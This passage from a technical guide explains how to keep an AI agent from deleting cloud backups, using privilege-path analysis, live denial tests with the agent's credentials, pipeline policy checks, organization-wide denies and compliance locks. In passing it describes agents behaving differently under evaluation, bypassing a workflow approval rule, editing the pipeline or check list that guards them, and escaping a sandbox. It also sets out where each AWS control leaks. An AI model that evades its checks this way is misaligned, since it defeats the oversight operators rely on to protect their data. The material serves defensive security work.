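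Permission graphs don't model software flaws or sandbox escapes, so a company needs network and host isolation to protect its backups from an agent that gets out that way.

### What official guidance asks for

The Australian-led guidance covers several things a pre-deployment review needs. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, giving them only the privileges those tasks require, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when needed. It also recommends requiring a person to approve the deletion of critical records and regularly assessing whether agents can bypass safeguards.

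The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance doesn't include a test of whether an agent can reach backup deletion. It mentions unintended role inheritance as a cause of excessive access but gives no method for tracing a chain of roles. A reviewer could follow its advice on the agent's own privileges and still miss User1's path through RoleA to RoleB.

If the company builds the approval rule into the agent's workflow, an agent that also has a command line and a credential that permits deletion can bypass the rule by sending the deletion request directly. To prevent this, the company has to give that credential to the system that handles approvals and keep it from the agent.

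The guidance also warns that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agents "nearly impossible". That is fair for predicting what an agent will do, but working out what its credentials permit is easier because that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* also reports the Directorate's advice that companies should increase an agent's autonomy only as their assurance measures mature. A company that follows this advice should repeat the path search at each increase, because every new tool or permission can add to S.

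### A release procedure

A company can combine these remedies into a procedure that an agent has to pass before release:

1. Fix S and T in writing before anyone searches. This stops someone from dropping an awkward credential after it has produced a path.
2. Collect data from every connected platform, as close to the same time as possible, and fill in the coverage list.
3. Search from everything in S to everything in T. Include cases where the agent needs two permissions that different roles hold, as with a removable vault lock.
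4. Have a person confirm each path, link by link, against the live policies. If a path is false, the person records which link fails and why, so that a later change to that policy reopens the question.
5. Remove edges, starting with those that several paths share.
6. Rerun the search with the same S and T. Repeat the test search from a principal known to be able to delete backups.
7. Try to delete a backup in a disposable vault with the agent's real credentials, and confirm that AWS refuses.

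Step 5 can save a lot of work. In a simple graph, the smallest number of edges that closes every path equals the largest number of paths that share no edge (Menger's theorem). The worked example has two such paths, one through role B and one through the repository, so the company has to remove at least two edges. Suppose role C could also change the code of a nightly function that deletes old snapshots. There would then be three paths, but removing two edges would still be enough, because the new path and the one through B both start with role A assuming role C.

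The smallest repair isn't always the best one. Role A assumes role C to deploy code, so removing that edge might leave the agent unable to do its job. It is often better to remove an edge near the backups. Narrowing B's trust policy also protects the vault from every other agent in the production account, though it leaves the path through the nightly function open. If the company can't close a path without stopping useful work, it has to lock the vault or keep the agent out.

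### Testing denials with the agent's real credentials

In the last step, the analyst creates a vault in the backup account with the same access policy as the real one but no lock, and puts a worthless backup in it. A script in the agent's environment then uses the agent's credentials to try to delete the backup, shorten its retention and carry out the other actions in T that affect only that vault.

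The analyst should check the credentials with a script rather than ask the agent to try deleting a backup. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, and an agent that declines to delete a backup may still have permission to do so.

The script should first make the same requests against a second, disposable backup, using a role that is allowed to delete it. If those requests fail, they are faulty, so a denial for the agent doesn't show that its credentials can't delete backups.

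#### Reading the error message

A request can fail for a reason that won't protect the real vault. AWS (2026) announced in January that its access-denied errors would identify the policy behind a denial, which makes such cases easier to spot. According to AWS's *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs*, the message identifies SCPs, RCPs, permissions boundaries, session policies and identity policies, but only if the request comes from the same account or organization as the policy. A vault's own access policy isn't on that list. AWS is adding the feature gradually, so it may not cover every service yet. Classmethod's *I Checked the Conditions Under Which the Policy ARN Is Displayed* (2026) reports that S3 has had it since 13 August.

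Suppose the company expects an SCP to stop the agent, but the error shows that a session policy denied the test request. If the agent's code can request another session without that policy, the agent may still be able to delete backups.

A lock can mislead the analyst in the same way. AWS documents a separate error for attempts to delete a backup from a locked vault. An agent that gets this error has probably passed the permission check, so it could delete the backup if someone removed the lock. The disposable vault therefore shouldn't have a lock.

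#### What the test adds and misses

A live request goes through the access rules AWS enforces, so it can settle points where the documentation is inconsistent, such as whether a permissions boundary blocks a user named in a trust policy. The policy simulator sends no real request, and AWS recommends a live check afterwards because the results can differ. The simulator doesn't support resource control policies, and its results may differ from live ones when one role assumes another or when several resource policies cover the same resource.

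The largest gap in a live deletion test is access gained through a chain of role assumptions. In the first example, AWS would refuse User1's own request, although User1 can delete backups through RoleB. The script therefore has to repeat the deletion requests as every principal the agent can reach. It should also try each role assumption that the company believes it has blocked, especially those the company removed in step 5. In the worked example, roles A, C and L would remain reachable after the repairs, as would R if the company had only removed R's retention permission. Trying ten actions as each of the four roles would take 40 requests.

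AWS may refuse a deletion in the disposable test vault but allow it in the real one, because the agent may have permission to delete only particular backups in the real vault. The analyst should search the policies for permissions that name the real vault or its backups, or that depend on their tags.

Some actions in T are too broad to test on a disposable vault. Closing an account affects everything in it, and `backup:UpdateRegionSettings` affects a whole region. The analyst has to rely on the graph and the simulator for these actions, or test them in a spare account with the same policies.

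Denied requests should also appear in the company's logs. If the security team has an alarm for attempts to delete backups, these requests are an easy way to test it.

### Policy checks in the pipeline

A company can check some policy changes before they take effect. In November 2023, AWS launched *custom policy checks*, which do this inside a build pipeline. Deployment continues if a policy meets the company's standards, and developers revise the policy if it doesn't, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023). AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* lists three kinds, which detect whether a new version of a policy grants more access than the old one, whether a policy grants specified access, and whether a resource policy allows public access.

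The second kind suits backup deletion best. According to AWS's *CheckAccessNotGranted* (2025), the pipeline submits one policy and a list of forbidden actions, resources or both. PASS means the policy allows none of the forbidden access, while FAIL means it might allow some. A company could use the actions in T as its list.

AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* gives an example of a pull request that changes a role's policy. The forbidden list contains `dynamodb:DeleteTable`, which permits deleting a database table. A separate reference policy rules out `iam:PassRole` for a group of sensitive roles. The changed policy allows `dynamodb:Delete*` and passing one of the sensitive roles, so it fails both checks. The check catches the wildcard because it evaluates what the policy allows, whereas a text search for `dynamodb:DeleteTable` would have missed it.

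In that example, the pipeline posts the failure as a comment on the pull request, which a person can use to decide whether to merge. The pipeline's deployment stage runs only if the checks succeed. The forbidden list and the reference policy are in a storage bucket. An agent that can write to that bucket, or edit the pipeline, could take backup deletion off the list and then submit its change. The company needs to prevent the agent from changing either the bucket or the pipeline.

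#### Why a passing policy can still be part of a path

Each check covers one policy, and a privilege path usually depends on several. In the first example, neither User1's policy nor RoleA's permits deletion, so both pass. RoleB's policy fails, but the company has made an exception because deleting backups is RoleB's job. User1 can still delete the backups even though each result is correct.

AWS suggests that security teams can automatically approve policies that conform to their standards. That would be risky if the list contained only deletion permissions, because a policy that lets an agent assume every role in the company would pass. The list should also include `sts:AssumeRole` on the backup roles and the escalation permissions that could lead to those roles.

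Checks on single policies can rule out chains if they cover a complete boundary. The isolation claim holds if there is some set of principals X such that:

- X contains everything in S
- no edge leads from a principal in X to one outside it
- no principal in X has a permission in T

For the worked example, X could be all the principals in the production account. A chain from there has to cross into the backup account, and a caller can assume a role in another account only if an identity policy in the caller's own account allows it. If no production policy allows `sts:AssumeRole` on a backup role, no chain of role assumptions can cross, however long. The pipeline can enforce that rule by checking each policy separately.

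Other kinds of edge can still cross the boundary. The repository in the worked example reached role R through GitHub, a route that requires no AWS identity policy. According to AWS, the checks also accept trust policies, so the pipeline can flag a change that would let more repositories use R. But it would miss a token for the backup account that somebody leaves in a file, or a policy change that an administrator makes directly in the AWS console.

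The company also has to check its existing policies once, because the pipeline examines only changes. AWS charges for each check for new access. The company can then reserve the full path search for changes that add role assumption, role passing or a federated link, and rely on the nightly search to catch any paths this misses.

### Preventing deletion instead of proving it unreachable

Path analysis is meant to show that the agent can't reach a principal with permission to delete backups. A company can also make that permission useless with an organization-wide deny or a permanent lock. It then has much less to prove through path analysis.

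#### An organization-wide deny

Suppose that the company in the worked example attaches an SCP to its backup account that denies the actions in T to everyone except the backup operators' role. Let D be all the principals whose other policies permit those actions, X those that the SCP doesn't restrict, and M those that can change or remove it. Before, the company had to show that R(S) contains nobody in D. Now it has to show:

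R(S) ∩ (X ∪ M) = ∅

D can grow whenever someone edits a policy, while X and M should stay small. The company's AWS scan missed the path through role R, but the SCP would have closed that path too, so that omission would have done no harm.

AWS says that an SCP restricts even an account's root user, apart from a short list of unrelated tasks. Exceptions to SCPs, such as service-linked roles and principals from outside the organization, belong in X. M also needs care, because disabling SCPs for the organization detaches them all, and re-enabling them doesn't reattach them. An administrator who turned SCPs off briefly to fix a problem could leave the backups unprotected without noticing. Repeating the live denial test would reveal the missing protection.

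An SCP can also stop legitimate work. AWS strongly recommends testing SCPs thoroughly before attaching them to a whole organization, by moving accounts into a test group one or a few at a time. Attaching the SCP only to the backup account limits the damage from a mistake, but it could still block the role that deletes expired backups, and the company would pay to store them until someone noticed.

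An SCP can list the actions it forbids or the actions it permits. AWS's *Strategies for using SCPs* says that listing forbidden actions requires less maintenance. But if AWS introduces a new action that can destroy a backup, an SCP of this kind won't block it until someone adds it to the list.

#### A permanent lock

Once its grace time has passed, a compliance-mode lock protects existing backups until their retention periods end, even from principals in X and M. The graph then has to cover only what the lock doesn't: customer-controlled encryption keys, account closure, and changes that stop new backups or shorten their retention.

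When the company locks a vault in compliance mode, it gives up the ability to correct mistakes. In the AWS community forum question *Job retention "Forever" in Compliance vault lock*, a user had accidentally sent a backup with no expiry date to a vault with a six-day lock and couldn't delete it. AWS explains that a backup's retention period is independent of the lock's limits, so the lock didn't shorten it. A maximum retention setting might have prevented the problem by rejecting the backup.

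That setting can also reject backups the company needs, so the company should set an alarm for failed backup jobs before making the lock permanent.

An administrator can also create a removable lock by accident. According to AWS's *PutBackupVaultLockConfiguration*, a lock can be removed at any time if the administrator doesn't specify a grace time. The analyst should confirm that `LockDate` is set and has passed before leaving the vault's deletion edges out of the graph.

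#### Choosing between them

The case for relying on path analysis is that it takes no access away from the people who run the system and covers assets that a company can't lock. A coding agent may need to change the production database every day, so the company can't forbid all changes to it, but the company can find out which other identities the agent could use to delete the database. The analysis requires tools and an analyst's time, which is needed again after every significant change. AWS, for instance, charges for internal access findings by the number of resources it monitors each month.

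Prevention seems the better basis for protecting the backups themselves, because it doesn't depend on knowing every credential the agent might find. A permanent lock on a separate copy of PocketOS's data would have protected that copy even if nobody knew what the domain token could do. The company could then focus its path analysis on the encryption keys, the backup plans and any unlocked copies.

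Some companies can't lock their backups permanently, for example because they have to erase customers' data from them on request. The best substitute is probably an organization-wide deny on backup deletion that exempts one role. The search would have to show that the agent can't reach that role or any identity that can change the deny, and the company would need to repeat the search whenever the role's trust policy changes.
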